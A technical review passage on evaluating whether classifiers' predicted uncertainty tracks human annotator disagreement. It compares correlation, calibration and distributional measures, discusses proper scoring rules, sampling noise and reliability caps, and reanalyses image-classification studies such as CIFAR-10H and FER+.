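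Small errors can also sharply lower a correlation when the items are about equally contested. In another example from the same paper, the human shares for two items are 0.33 and 0.4, and a model predicts 0.4 and 0.33. Each prediction is off by only 0.07, but the correlation is −1. A second model predicts 0.15 and 0.4, and its correlation is 1 even though its predictions are further from the human shares on average.

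A simpler test asks only whether a model can detect contested items. Suppose a comment counts as contested when fewer than 70% of people choose the same rating. The joke, the insult and the satire qualify. If the model flags every comment for which its own top probability is below 0.7, it flags the insult and the satire but misses the joke. Its precision, the share of flagged comments that are contested, is 1, and its recall, the share of contested comments that it flags, is 2/3. The usual summary is the F1 score,

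F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which here is 0.80. Bisharat and colleagues' pairwise test needs no cutoff on the model's probabilities. Here the contested comment has a higher predicted entropy than the greeting in all three pairs, for a score of 1, because the model puts the comments in a usable order even though the joke falls on the wrong side of 0.7.

F1 can be high simply because most items are disputed. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* counts an item as disputed if its ratings differ at all. On a set of toxic comments, every model had an F1 of about 0.92. About 85% of those comments were disputed, so a program that flagged all of them would have a precision of 0.85, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.92. The models' scores are therefore no evidence that they can tell disputed comments from the rest.

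### The size of the spread

The simplest measure of size is the entropy error, which Baan and colleagues define for each item as

entropy error = H(predicted distribution) − H(human distribution).

A negative value means the model's prediction is less spread out than people's opinions. The errors for the four comments are 0, −0.285, 0 and 0. Positive and negative errors cancel in an average, so the average of their absolute values, here 0.071, is usually more informative. In Baan and colleagues' experiment, temperature scaling changed RoBERTa's average error from negative to positive, but the average absolute error fell only from 0.30 to 0.21, partly because scaling created new positive errors.

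For ratings, researchers can use the mean squared error between the predicted variance v̂ᵢ and the human variance vᵢ, (1/N) Σᵢ (v̂ᵢ − vᵢ)². This is 0.147 for the four comments, nearly all of it from the satire. Squared error can differ widely between models whose correlations with human variance are similar. On the toxic comments, a baseline trained on yes/no labels had a correlation of 0.290 and a squared error of 2.203, while a model trained to predict the variance directly had a correlation of 0.308 and a squared error of 1.005. The baseline's error is probably larger because the variance of a yes/no vote can't exceed 0.25, while the variance of ratings from 0 to 4 can reach 4. Squared errors are also hard to compare across datasets whose rating scales have different ranges.

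A program can achieve a low squared error without telling items apart. If it predicted the average human variance, 0.4975, for all four comments, its error would be 0.106, lower than the model's 0.147. Trained models tend to make predictions like this. In the same study, predicted variances clustered in the middle of the range, too high for items on which people agreed and too low for the most disputed ones.

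Variance calibration asks whether predicted variances are right on average. It comes from regression, where a model predicts a number μ and a variance σ² for each input. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019), a model is calibrated if, among all inputs with the same predicted variance σ², the average squared error of μ equals σ². To test this, researchers sort predictions into M groups of similar predicted variance and calculate the expected normalized calibration error,

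ENCE = (1/M) Σⱼ |RMVⱼ − RMSEⱼ| / RMVⱼ,

where RMVⱼ is the square root of the average predicted variance in group j and RMSEⱼ is the square root of the average squared error.

Squared error isn't the same as human disagreement. If m and v are the mean and variance of people's ratings of an item, the expected squared distance between μ and a randomly chosen person's rating is

v + (m − μ)².

The second term is the squared error in the model's mean. For the insult, people's mean rating is 1.5 and the model's is 0.5, so the expected squared error is 0.45 + 1 = 1.45, even though the model predicted the human variance of 0.45 exactly. Averaging the ratings first doesn't help, because the error against their mean m is (m − μ)², which doesn't include human disagreement.

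A test of human spread should therefore replace the squared error with the average human variance. If the greeting and the satire form one group and the joke and the insult another, the average predicted variances are 0.170 and 0.369, and the average human variances are 0.545 and 0.450. This gives a calibration error of 0.45. The usual version, calculated from the expected squared errors, gives 0.81 because it also counts the model's errors in predicting the average rating.

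Like ECE, variance calibration allows errors to cancel within a group. It also doesn't require the predicted variances to differ between items. A model that gave every item the same variance, equal to its average squared error, would have an ENCE of zero. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025) nevertheless says that ENCE captures sharpness, meaning how narrow the predictions are, as well as accuracy. To address this limitation, the 2019 paper separately measures how much the predicted variances differ from one another.

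### The whole distribution

If 20% of people would call a comment hateful and a model predicts 80%, the human and predicted variances are both 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the entropies are also equal. The model predicts the right amount of disagreement but the wrong majority. The insult example shows the same error with three ratings. Only a measure that compares the predicted and human shares for each label can detect this error.

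Total variation distance adds up the absolute differences and halves the result. With πₖ for the human share of label k and fₖ for the model's probability,

TVD = ½ Σₖ |fₖ − πₖ|.

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest error the model makes about any set of labels. For the joke it is 0.20, because the model overstates "not offensive" by that amount. Some researchers instead report the Manhattan distance, which omits the ½. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* uses "distributional alignment" to mean the average total variation distance on yes/no items, so lower values are better despite the name.

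In the Brier score, Σₖ (fₖ − πₖ)², one large error counts for more than several small ones.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π‖f) = Σₖ πₖ ln(πₖ / fₖ).

The surprisal of a label is the negative logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave it. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) explains that KL divergence with the human distribution first is the average extra surprisal from using the model's probabilities in place of the true shares of people who chose each label. It is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a label that somebody chose, as it does for the satire. One such item makes the average over a whole dataset infinite.

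This happens easily when researchers estimate a language model's distribution by asking it the same question repeatedly. For *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how urgently patients need care, they queried each model five times per case, so a label with a true probability of 10% would fail to appear in 59% of cases. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m = (π + f)/2:

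JSD = ½ KL(π‖m) + ½ KL(f‖m).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms. Some papers, including Riedler and colleagues', report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is larger. For example, a divergence of 0.25 corresponds to a distance of 0.5.

Unlike the measures above, earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, uses the order of the ratings. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For equally spaced ratings, you can calculate it by finding the share of ratings at or below each point on the scale in each distribution, then adding up the absolute differences between the two. With only two labels, it equals total variation distance.

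| Comment | TVD | Brier | KL | JSD | Earth mover's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joke | 0.20 | 0.065 | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.25 |
| Insult | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.286 | 1.00 |
| Satire | 0.50 | 0.500 | ∞ | 0.500 | 0.50 |

Total variation distance and the Brier score give the same error for the insult and the satire. Jensen–Shannon divergence gives a larger error for the satire, because the model and the people each used a rating that the other never did. Earth mover's distance is twice as large for the insult, because half the probability has to move two steps instead of one. Earth mover's distance gives the sensible ordering for medical urgency, where a two-step error could mean sending home a patient who needs treatment today.

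Baan and colleagues also propose a ranking score, the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as people do. It is 0.5 here, because the order matches for the greeting and the joke but not for the other two items. The score is stricter than accuracy, which requires only the top label to match, but it doesn't depend on the size of the shares. A prediction of (0.34, 0.33, 0.32, 0.01) would count as a match for human shares of (0.97, 0.02, 0.01, 0).

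A model can match the distribution of human votes more closely without getting better at ranking items by how much people disagree. Kohli also trained models on majority labels softened by a fixed amount, a method called label smoothing. Smoothing of 0.2 reduced KL divergence from the votes from 0.226 to 0.175 and the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.098, but the entropy correlation barely changed, at 0.483 against 0.487. The model became less confident in general but no better at identifying which items people dispute. Similarly, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues found that the language model Qwen3-8B was much closer to human emotion labels than GPT-5.4-mini, with divergences of 0.453 and 0.558, though their entropy correlations were almost equal, at 0.235 and 0.228.

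To explain the result for smoothing, Kohli groups items by the probability the model gives to a label and splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = calibration error − resolution + variation in the human shares.

Resolution is high when the average human share differs greatly between groups. It mainly reflects whether the model predicts which label people favor, so it can't replace an entropy or variance correlation. Suppose people split 80/20 in favor of "yes" on half the items and 80/20 in favor of "no" on the rest, and a model always gives 0.9 to the majority label. Its entropy never changes, yet its resolution is as high as it can be, because the items to which it gives a high probability of "yes" get more "yes" votes. Kohli is therefore mistaken to equate resolution with the ability to sort items by ambiguity, and to expect it to be near zero for a model that is equally uncertain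 about everything.

### Proper scoring rules

The measures above assume that the human shares are known. In practice, researchers have only a sample of votes, sometimes just one per item. A measure that works with known shares can then give the wrong forecast a better score.

Statisticians study this problem with scoring rules, which score a forecast once the outcome is known. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who knows that 60% of people will say "yes" gets the best expected score by forecasting 60%.

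Baan and colleagues list being a proper scoring rule among the advantages of total variation distance over ECE, and cite Gneiting and Raftery. A short derivation shows that it isn't one. Suppose a single person chooses label y, so the observed distribution is 1 for y and 0 for everything else. The model's probability for y is too low by 1 − f_y, and its other probabilities are too high by the same total. Half the sum is

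TVD = 1 − f_y.

A randomly chosen person picks label k with probability πₖ, so the expected distance is

1 − Σₖ πₖ fₖ.

The sum is an average of the human shares, weighted by the model's probabilities. Its maximum is the largest share, reached when the model puts all its probability on the majority label. Complete certainty in that label therefore gives the lowest expected distance, however divided people are.

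The logarithmic score, −ln f_y, and the Brier score behave differently. Their expected values are

log: H(π) + KL(π‖f),

Brier: (1 − Σₖ πₖ²) + Σₖ (fₖ − πₖ)².

In each case the first term depends only on the people, and the second is zero when the forecast is correct and positive otherwise. *Predictive Independence Testing, Predictive Conditional Independence Testing, and Predictive Graphical Modelling* (2017) includes short proofs that both scores are lowest at the true distribution. The table gives expected scores for three forecasts of the human shares for the joke, which are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Lower scores are better.

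| Forecast | TVD | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.540 | 0.898 |
| Overconfident: 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.605 | 1.003 |
| Certain: 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.800 | ∞ |

Gneiting and Raftery's paper points to the same conclusion. One of their examples of an improper rule is the linear score, which is the probability given to the outcome. One minus that score is the total variation distance from a single label. They also cite Leonard Savage's result that, for two outcomes, a symmetric distance can come from a proper rule only if it depends on the squared difference between the probabilities. This excludes total variation distance, which is the absolute difference.

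More votes reduce the problem. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) extends the idea of a proper rule to forecasts compared with a sample of k observations. It proves that KL divergence and the Brier score favor the true distribution for every k, while total variation distance is guaranteed to favor it only as k grows without limit. For example, if 70% of people would say "yes" and five of them vote, the expected distance is 0.173 for the truthful forecast of 0.7 but 0.167 for a forecast of 0.8. The forecast with the lowest expected distance is the median of the possible vote shares, which here is four votes out of five, or 0.8. With ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item, the median is 0.7, so the error in Baan and colleagues' claim has little effect on their results.

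Jensen–Shannon divergence is also unreliable with single labels. In the same 70/30 case, its expected value against one vote is 0.266 for the correct forecast of 0.7, but only 0.259 for a forecast of 0.8. Earth mover's distance tends to favor forecasts with too little spread. In an example from Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The true distribution has an expected distance of 1/3 from a single observation, while a forecast of exactly 0.5 has an expected distance of 1/4. Squaring the differences between the cumulative shares before adding them up fixes this. The squared version still takes the order of the ratings into account and is proper for any number of votes. It gives 0, 0.043, 0.5 and 0.25 for the four comments, so the error on the insult is still twice the error on the satire.

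Researchers don't always choose the proper rule. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports on a competition to predict how annotators' votes divide. Earlier rounds used cross-entropy, the average logarithmic score over the votes. The organizers replaced it with Manhattan distance, and with earth mover's distance for ordered ratings, citing evidence that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively. Cross-entropy is hard to interpret because even a perfect forecast scores 1.097 on the loom pair and 0 on the marathon pair. But subtracting the human entropy, which turns cross-entropy into KL divergence, fixes this without changing how models rank on the same votes. The new distances are easier to interpret, but on items with few votes they can favor a forecast other than the true distribution.

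### Matching the measure to the claim

The values in this table are for the four comments together.

| Claim about a model | Suitable measure | Value | What a good value can conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is less certain where people disagree more | Variance correlation; entropy correlation | 0.32; 0.85 | Every spread too small; majority reversed |
| It can flag contested items | F1; share of pairs in the right order | 0.80; 1.00 | Nearly all items contested (F1); wrong size of spread |
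| Its spread is the right size on each item | Mean absolute entropy error; squared error of variance | 0.071; 0.147 | Majority reversed; no ability to order items |
| Its variance is right on average | Variance calibration against human variance | 0.45 | Errors that cancel within groups; the same variance for every item |
| It ranks the labels as people do | Ranking score | 0.50 | Wrong shares |
| It predicts the shares, with many votes per item | Total variation distance; Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.30; 0.21 | Poor ordering of items by disagreement |
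| It predicts the shares, with few votes per item | Brier score; KL divergence | 0.27; ∞ | Poor ordering of items by disagreement |
| It predicts ordered ratings | Earth mover's distance with many votes; its squared version with few | 0.44; 0.20 | Poor ordering of items by disagreement |

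## How many human labels does a fair test need, and whose?

The votes on an item are a sample of opinion, often a small one, so the human spread that researchers compare with a model's is an estimate. Sampling error can make a good model look bad. The votes also come from particular people following particular instructions, and a different group might have split differently.

### Five votes on an 80/20 question

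Suppose 80% of people would answer "yes" to a question, and a model predicts exactly that. If five annotators vote, they all agree with probability 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 0.328. So about a third of the time, the data show no disagreement, and the model's 20% for "no" looks like a mistake.

| Split of the five votes | Probability | Entropy | Variance, dividing by n | Variance, dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
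| 5 to 0 | 0.328 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.416 | 0.500 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.256 | 0.673 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Average over many samples | | 0.380 | 0.128 | 0.160 |
| True value | | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.160 |

The sample entropy is too low on average because a unanimous vote lowers it by 0.5, while a 3–2 vote raises it by only 0.17. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, gives the standard approximation for this bias. In the units used here, the average shortfall is

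(K − 1) / (2n),

where K is the effective number of labels and n the number of votes. For the example this is 0.10, close to the actual 0.12. Adding it back helps, but no formula removes the bias entirely. The average of any estimate based on n votes is a polynomial in the true shares, and entropy is not a polynomial.

Dividing the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 instead of n, as *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* does, makes the variance exactly right on average, but not for each item. Five votes can give 0, 0.20 or 0.30, but never the true 0.16. When every item has the same number of votes, the correction multiplies all the variances by the same amount and leaves correlations unchanged. When the numbers differ, uncorrected variances are lower on average for items with fewer votes, even if opinion is equally divided.

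Inoshita shows how much the choice of estimator can matter. The lowest possible error rate against a randomly chosen annotator is 1 minus the share of annotators who chose the most common label, averaged over items. GoEmotions has about 3.4 raters per comment. With its labels merged into seven classes, Inoshita's estimates of this minimum ranged from 0.258, using the raw vote shares, to 0.391, using a method designed for small samples. Depending on the estimator, unavoidable errors made up between 38% and an impossible 103% of one classifier's errors. The only claim that held under every method was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

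### How noise limits a correlation

Reliability is the proportion of the variance in a set of measurements that comes from real differences, a definition that Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, take from the theory of mental tests. Here the measurements are the spreads calculated from each item's votes. If the noise in them is unrelated to both the true spread and the model's predictions, then

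observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability.

The noise adds variation to the human values that is unrelated to the model's values, so it lowers the correlation between them. Even for a perfect model, whose true correlation is 1, the highest expected correlation is √reliability. Testing more items makes the measured correlation more precise but doesn't raise this cap.

Researchers can estimate the cap by randomly splitting each item's annotators into two equal halves. They calculate the spread in each half and correlate the two sets of values across items. This correlation, r½, is too low for the full set because each half has only half the votes. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for that:

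reliability = 2r½ / (1 + r½).

Suppose ten people rate each comment, and the variances computed from two groups of five correlate at 0.25. The reliability of the ten-person variance is 0.50 / 1.25 = 0.40, which caps a model's expected correlation with it at √0.40 = 0.63. If a model's variance correlation is 0.45, its estimated true correlation is 0.45 / 0.63 = 0.71.

The cap often explains only part of a low score. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applies the method to average ratings of how safe streets look in photographs. The halves correlated at 0.356, which gives a reliability of 0.525 and a cap of 0.725 (the paper prints 0.737). The model's correlation was 0.262, or about 0.36 after correction, so most of the shortfall came from the model. Given the paper's figure of 0.138 for the reliability of a single rating, the cap with 20 ratings per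 image would be about 0.87.

Spread is harder to test this way than an average. Each half needs at least two votes to have any spread, so the test can't use items with three votes, which are common in emotion and hate-speech data. The Spearman–Brown formula also assumes that doubling the votes halves the noise variance, which is true of averages but only roughly true of variances and entropies.

A model's predictions can be noisy too. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) therefore lowers the cap on the score to √(human reliability × model reliability), and estimates model reliability from the average correlation between the predictions of ten model variants. This lower cap suits a claim about a type of model, but a single finished model makes fixed predictions, so only human noise limits its score.

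### Which published correlations lack a cap

ChaosNLI has 100 votes per item, enough to measure how much noise smaller samples add. Kohli calculated entropies from smaller samples of those votes and correlated them with the entropies from all 100. The correlation was 0.44 with three votes, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with 20. A model that predicted every 100-vote entropy exactly would therefore reach a correlation of only 0.44 when tested against three votes per item.

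If the noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of votes, the figures for 10 and 20 votes imply a cap of about 0.95 for the full 100. Kohli's model trained on majority labels reached only 0.487, and the one trained on vote shares reached 0.643. Noise cannot explain scores this far below the cap, so both models miss much of the variation in human disagreement.

Kohli also tested models against 20 annotators whose votes were not used in training. The correlations fell to 0.425 for majority labels and 0.577 for vote shares, declines of 13% and 10%. The noise in 20 votes should lower them by about 15%, so the smaller number of votes can account for the whole decline.

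Other studies don't report a cap. Singh and Pakrashi found correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 between the entropies of image classifiers and of human votes, and concluded that model uncertainty largely fails to track human ambiguity. They calculated the human entropies from at most ten votes per face and about 51 per photograph, without correcting the entropies or estimating their reliability. Noise in the votes could explain some of the weakness of the correlations, but their study can't show how much. The caps for ChaosNLI don't apply here, because nearly all of its items are contested. A dataset that also includes many clear items has larger real differences in spread between items, which usually makes the measurements more reliable.

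The variance correlations in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* have the same problem. They were 0.34 to 0.39 for offensive language (about four ratings per item), 0.29 to 0.31 for toxic comments (about five), and 0.42 to 0.45 for hate speech (about 11). The dataset with the most ratings per item has the highest correlations, as expected if sampling noise lowers them, but the datasets also differ in subject and rating scale. The paper acknowledges that sampling noise may affect its results.

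These correlations probably underestimate how well the models track the spread of human opinion, so low values can't be attributed entirely to the models. Comparisons between models on the same items are safer, since the same cap on correlation applies to all of them.

### How many votes are enough?

Baan and colleagues measured noise by comparing distributions of errors rather than by using correlations. In the 2022 experiment that used 20 votes to predict all 100, they drew two samples of 20 votes for each sentence pair and measured each sample's error by total variation distance. Across pairs, the two samples' errors had almost identical distributions, with a KL divergence of 0.004. The KL divergence between the first sample's error distribution and RoBERTa's was 0.688, or 0.611 after temperature scaling.

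The figure of 0.004 doesn't show that 20 votes are precise, because over some 1,500 pairs any two samples of equal size would have similar error distributions, even with only three votes per pair. The size of the errors is more informative. If people split 75/20/5 over a pair, the shares in a sample of 20 votes will be off by a total variation distance of about 0.09 on average, and the shares in a sample of three by about 0.25. RoBERTa's average error was 0.26, so by this rough comparison it predicted the vote about as well as asking three people would.

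Training needs fewer votes than testing. Kohli trained models on vote shares from samples of different sizes, but always tested them against all 100 votes. Training on all 100 votes gave better results than training on majority labels, and the table shows how much of that improvement was achieved at each sample size.

| Votes per training item | Improvement in KL divergence | Improvement in entropy correlation |
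|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About ten votes per item are enough for a model to learn what share of people choose each label, but it needs 20 to 50 to learn which items divide people. The pattern was similar on a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, where training on three votes per item gave 90% of the improvement on the first task and 62% on the second. A model can average out some of the noise across its training items, which isn't possible in a test that compares spreads item by item. Kohli also used all 100 votes to decide when to stop training, so a project with only a few votes per item at every stage would probably do worse.

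### Whose opinions count?

More votes make an estimate more precise only for the group that supplied them. Inoshita defines the human label distribution relative to the population of annotators, their instructions, the context and the set of labels. Changing any of these can change the correct answer for the model.

Suppose 90% of one group and 30% of another would call a comment hateful. If the annotators come equally from both groups, 60% of them will call it hateful. If only a fifth come from the first group, 42% will, which changes the majority label but leaves the variance of the labels at about 0.24.

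Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, looked for such groups in four datasets on toxicity, hate speech and chatbot safety. Their score is 0 when ratings form a single peak and approaches 1 when they form two separate peaks of equal height. They compared the score within each demographic group with the average score for random groups of the same size. Race made a statistically significant difference in three datasets, and gender in at least two.

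The evidence that these groups differ is stronger than the evidence of how they differ. By the paper's formula, a positive result means that a group is more divided internally than a random group, but the paper describes it as disagreement with outsiders. For African American annotators, the result was also positive in one chatbot dataset and negative in the other.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also warn against pooling ratings across comments. If men find one comment toxic and women find another toxic, the two groups can look identical once their ratings are combined. Researchers have to compare the groups within each comment, which takes many annotators. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that estimates improved little beyond 20 annotators per comment, but only the chatbot datasets had that many, and people disagreed very little about most of those conversations.

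Instructions can also encourage or discourage personal judgment. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) mentions "descriptive" annotation, which encourages annotators to give their own view. Detailed rules for every case are meant to do the opposite, and little spread in the labels may then mean only that annotators followed the rules.

The human label distribution also depends on how the question is asked and how the answers are counted. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio asked people to answer "yes," "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits that an image might show. They gave no examples of correctly labeled uncertainty, to avoid steering the answers. They then counted "unsure" in two ways, as a full vote and as half a vote. If someone answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9, the first rule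 splits their label 50/50 between the two digits and the second splits it 67/33.

A split-half test can't detect any of these effects. Both halves come from the same pool and follow the same instructions, so a bias they share counts as reliable.

### Mistakes and real disagreement

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate mistakes from real disagreement by asking annotators to review their own work. Four people labeled 500 items from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

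| Labels kept | Distinct labels over 500 items | Labels per item | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by their own author | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by most of the others | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

When annotators reviewed their own labels, they judged about 15% of the distinct labels to be errors, yet many items still had more than one valid label. The last row is weaker evidence about errors, because removing labels that most other annotators reject is bound to raise agreement and can also remove a sound minority reading. Self-review is imperfect too, since annotators saw everyone's explanations and may have changed their minds instead of spotting a mistake.

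Chew and colleagues reanalyzed these data and found that whether people rejected their own labels depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the item. The odds of self-rejection were about a third lower on ambiguous items. The size of the differences between annotators is uncertain because there were only four, but the result gives no support to the idea that contested items are simply the ones where people make the most mistakes.

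Mistakes can still distort the comparison with a model. If annotators choose one of three labels at random 10% of the time, the expected shares on a unanimous item become 93.3/3.3/3.3, and their entropy rises from 0 to 0.29. The expected shares on an evenly split item don't change. Random answers add apparent disagreement to clear items, while small samples understate real disagreement on contested ones. Both effects shrink the differences between items that a correlation depends on. When Inoshita estimated and removed this kind of noise from GoEmotions, the lowest estimate of unavoidable error fell from 0.258 to 0.197.

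Checks with obvious answers can catch careless annotators without penalizing unusual opinions. Pavlovic and colleagues included three such checks and excluded anyone who failed one. Excluding people because they often disagree with the majority is riskier, since it can remove a group that consistently holds a different view. *NUTMEG* (2025) is a statistical alternative that estimates each annotator's competence while allowing different groups to have different correct labels, so it can discount spam without treating all disagreement as spam.

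## Do ordinary classifiers hesitate where people disagree?

Classifiers that learn from one label per item are usually less certain about items people disagree about, but the tendency is weak. Singh and Pakrashi tested this with eight pretrained image classifiers from the ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 families. They fine-tuned each one on CIFAR-10's single labels or on the majority votes in FER+, then compared its uncertainty on the test images with the entropy of the human votes.

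Spearman's correlation between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Measuring uncertainty by entropy or by the top probability made little difference. Averaging the entropies of all eight models gave correlations of 0.363 and 0.572, slightly better than the best single model. The entropy of the eight models' top answers gave lower correlations, 0.315 and 0.421.

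Singh and Pakrashi suggest that the match is closer on FER+ because its training labels come from majority votes. That may be part of the reason, but the datasets also differ in other ways. Average human entropy, as a share of its maximum, was 0.247 on FER+ and only 0.075 on CIFAR-10H, so there was more disagreement to detect on FER+. The faces in FER+ were also harder to classify. The larger MobileNet classified 79% of them correctly, compared with 95% of the CIFAR-10H images.

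Some of the correlation may come from differences between categories rather than between images within a category. People disagreed most about contempt, disgust and fear in FER+, and about deer and cats in CIFAR-10H, and the models' disagreement followed the same order. A model that was less certain about every deer image would show a positive correlation even if its uncertainty was no higher for the deer images that confuse people.

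### Eight models against 51 people

Singh and Pakrashi put more emphasis on how often the models agreed when people did not. On 50.4% of the CIFAR-10H images and 33.5% of the FER+ images, all eight models gave the same answer but people disagreed. Overall, the models were unanimous on 83.5% of the CIFAR-10H images, while people were unanimous on only 35.7%.

A group of 51 people, however, has many more chances to include a dissenter than a group of eight models. Suppose no photograph is ambiguous, and every vote, human or model, independently strays from the right answer 2% of the time. The shares of unanimous photographs would be

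51 voters: 0.98⁵¹ = 0.357,

8 voters: 0.98⁸ = 0.851.

These figures are close to the reported 35.7% and 83.5%. The models would agree while people disagreed on (1 − 0.357) × 0.851 = 54.7% of photographs, more than the 50.4% Singh and Pakrashi observed.

This calculation doesn't show that the human votes in CIFAR-10H are slips. Slips at that rate would produce an average human entropy of about 0.04 on the same scale, a little over half the actual 0.075, so people disagree far more about some photographs than others. The dissenting votes also tend to go to similar animals, such as deer and horses. But some votes are probably slips, because Peterson and colleagues asked each participant to sort 200 tiny images as quickly and accurately as possible, and kept anyone who scored at least 75% on the obvious ones.

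The effect of group size doesn't depend on the 2% figure. If one person in 51 dissents on a photograph, eight voters drawn at random from the 51 will miss that person 84% of the time. A fairer comparison would repeatedly draw eight human votes per photograph and count how often all eight agree.

Group size explains less on FER+, where at most ten people judged each face. People were unanimous on 28.0% of the faces. If ten votes with a constant error rate produced that figure, eight votes would be unanimous on about 36%. The models were unanimous on 56.3%, so they agree with one another more than people do, even after allowing for group size.

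This doesn't mean their probabilities are wrong, because a model's "vote" is only its top label, which discards its uncertainty. If eight models predicted the human vote shares perfectly, all eight would vote for the more popular label on an image that splits people 70/30. They would be unanimous on every image without a tie for first place, including nearly all of the 64.4% of photographs and 72.0% of faces that divide people, so they would do worse on this test than the real models.

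The rank correlations are sounder evidence because they use the predicted probabilities and compare only the order of the images. They don't require equal numbers of human and model votes, and extra human votes make the order more precise instead of making more images count as disputed. Sampling noise still lowers these correlations, and the many images tied at zero human entropy lower them slightly. With 35.7% of images tied and the rest distinct, a model that ordered the rest perfectly could still reach √(1 − 0.357³) = 0.98.

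Even the unanimity data show that model agreement separates contested images from clear ones to some extent, although Singh and Pakrashi conclude that it doesn't. The models disagreed with one another on 7% of the photographs where people were unanimous and on 22% of those where people weren't. On FER+ the figures were 19% and 54%.

### Disagreement above a confidence threshold

Many automated systems accept a classifier's answer when its confidence is high and send the rest to a person. To see what this rule would miss, Singh and Pakrashi looked at images where the models' average confidence exceeded 0.95. In the table, disagreement is entropy divided by its maximum possible value, and the last row is calculated from the others.

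| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| Images above the threshold | 84.0% | 49.1% |
| Disagreement among models, above the threshold | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| Disagreement among people, above the threshold | 0.057 | 0.156 |
| Disagreement among people, all images | 0.075 | 0.247 |
| Disagreement among people, below the threshold | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The threshold removes almost all disagreement among the models but leaves much of the disagreement among people. On FER+, the remaining human disagreement is 0.156, the value that one dissenter in ten would produce. On CIFAR-10H, it is 0.057, which is between the values for one and two dissenters in 51. These are averages, so people could disagree far more about some images above the threshold.

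Confidence is still informative, since people disagree two to three times as much about images below the confidence threshold as about those above it. Singh and Pakrashi say that the images people found ambiguous are mostly above the threshold. When disagreement is measured by entropy, this is true for CIFAR-10H, where 64% of all human disagreement is above the threshold, but not for FER+, where only 31% is.

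### Better uncertainty methods help little on images

In *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) tried six ways of estimating uncertainty on three image datasets. They trained a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10H and for CIFAR-N, another set of labels for CIFAR photographs. For ImageNet-16H, a set of 4,800 photographs with added visual noise, they trained a ResNet-50 on clean images and tested it on the noisy ones. CIFAR-N and ImageNet-16H have only about four to six votes per image.

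Their baseline was dropout, which repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and averages the results. They also tested isotonic regression and an ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks. Two other methods changed the training to improve calibration, and the sixth, DEUP, estimated epistemic uncertainty.

| Method | CIFAR-10H | CIFAR-N | ImageNet-16H |
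|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.22 | 0.003 | 0.34 |
| Ensemble | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.35 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty-aware training (EUAT) | 0.21 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Class-adaptive calibration (CALS) | 0.22 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| DEUP | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

The figures are Pearson correlations between model entropy and human entropy. Mendes and colleagues report weak but statistically significant correlations on CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H, so their conclusion that there is no clear correlation is too strong for those two datasets. DEUP's low scores are unsurprising, since a good estimate of what a model hasn't learned needn't match disagreement among people.

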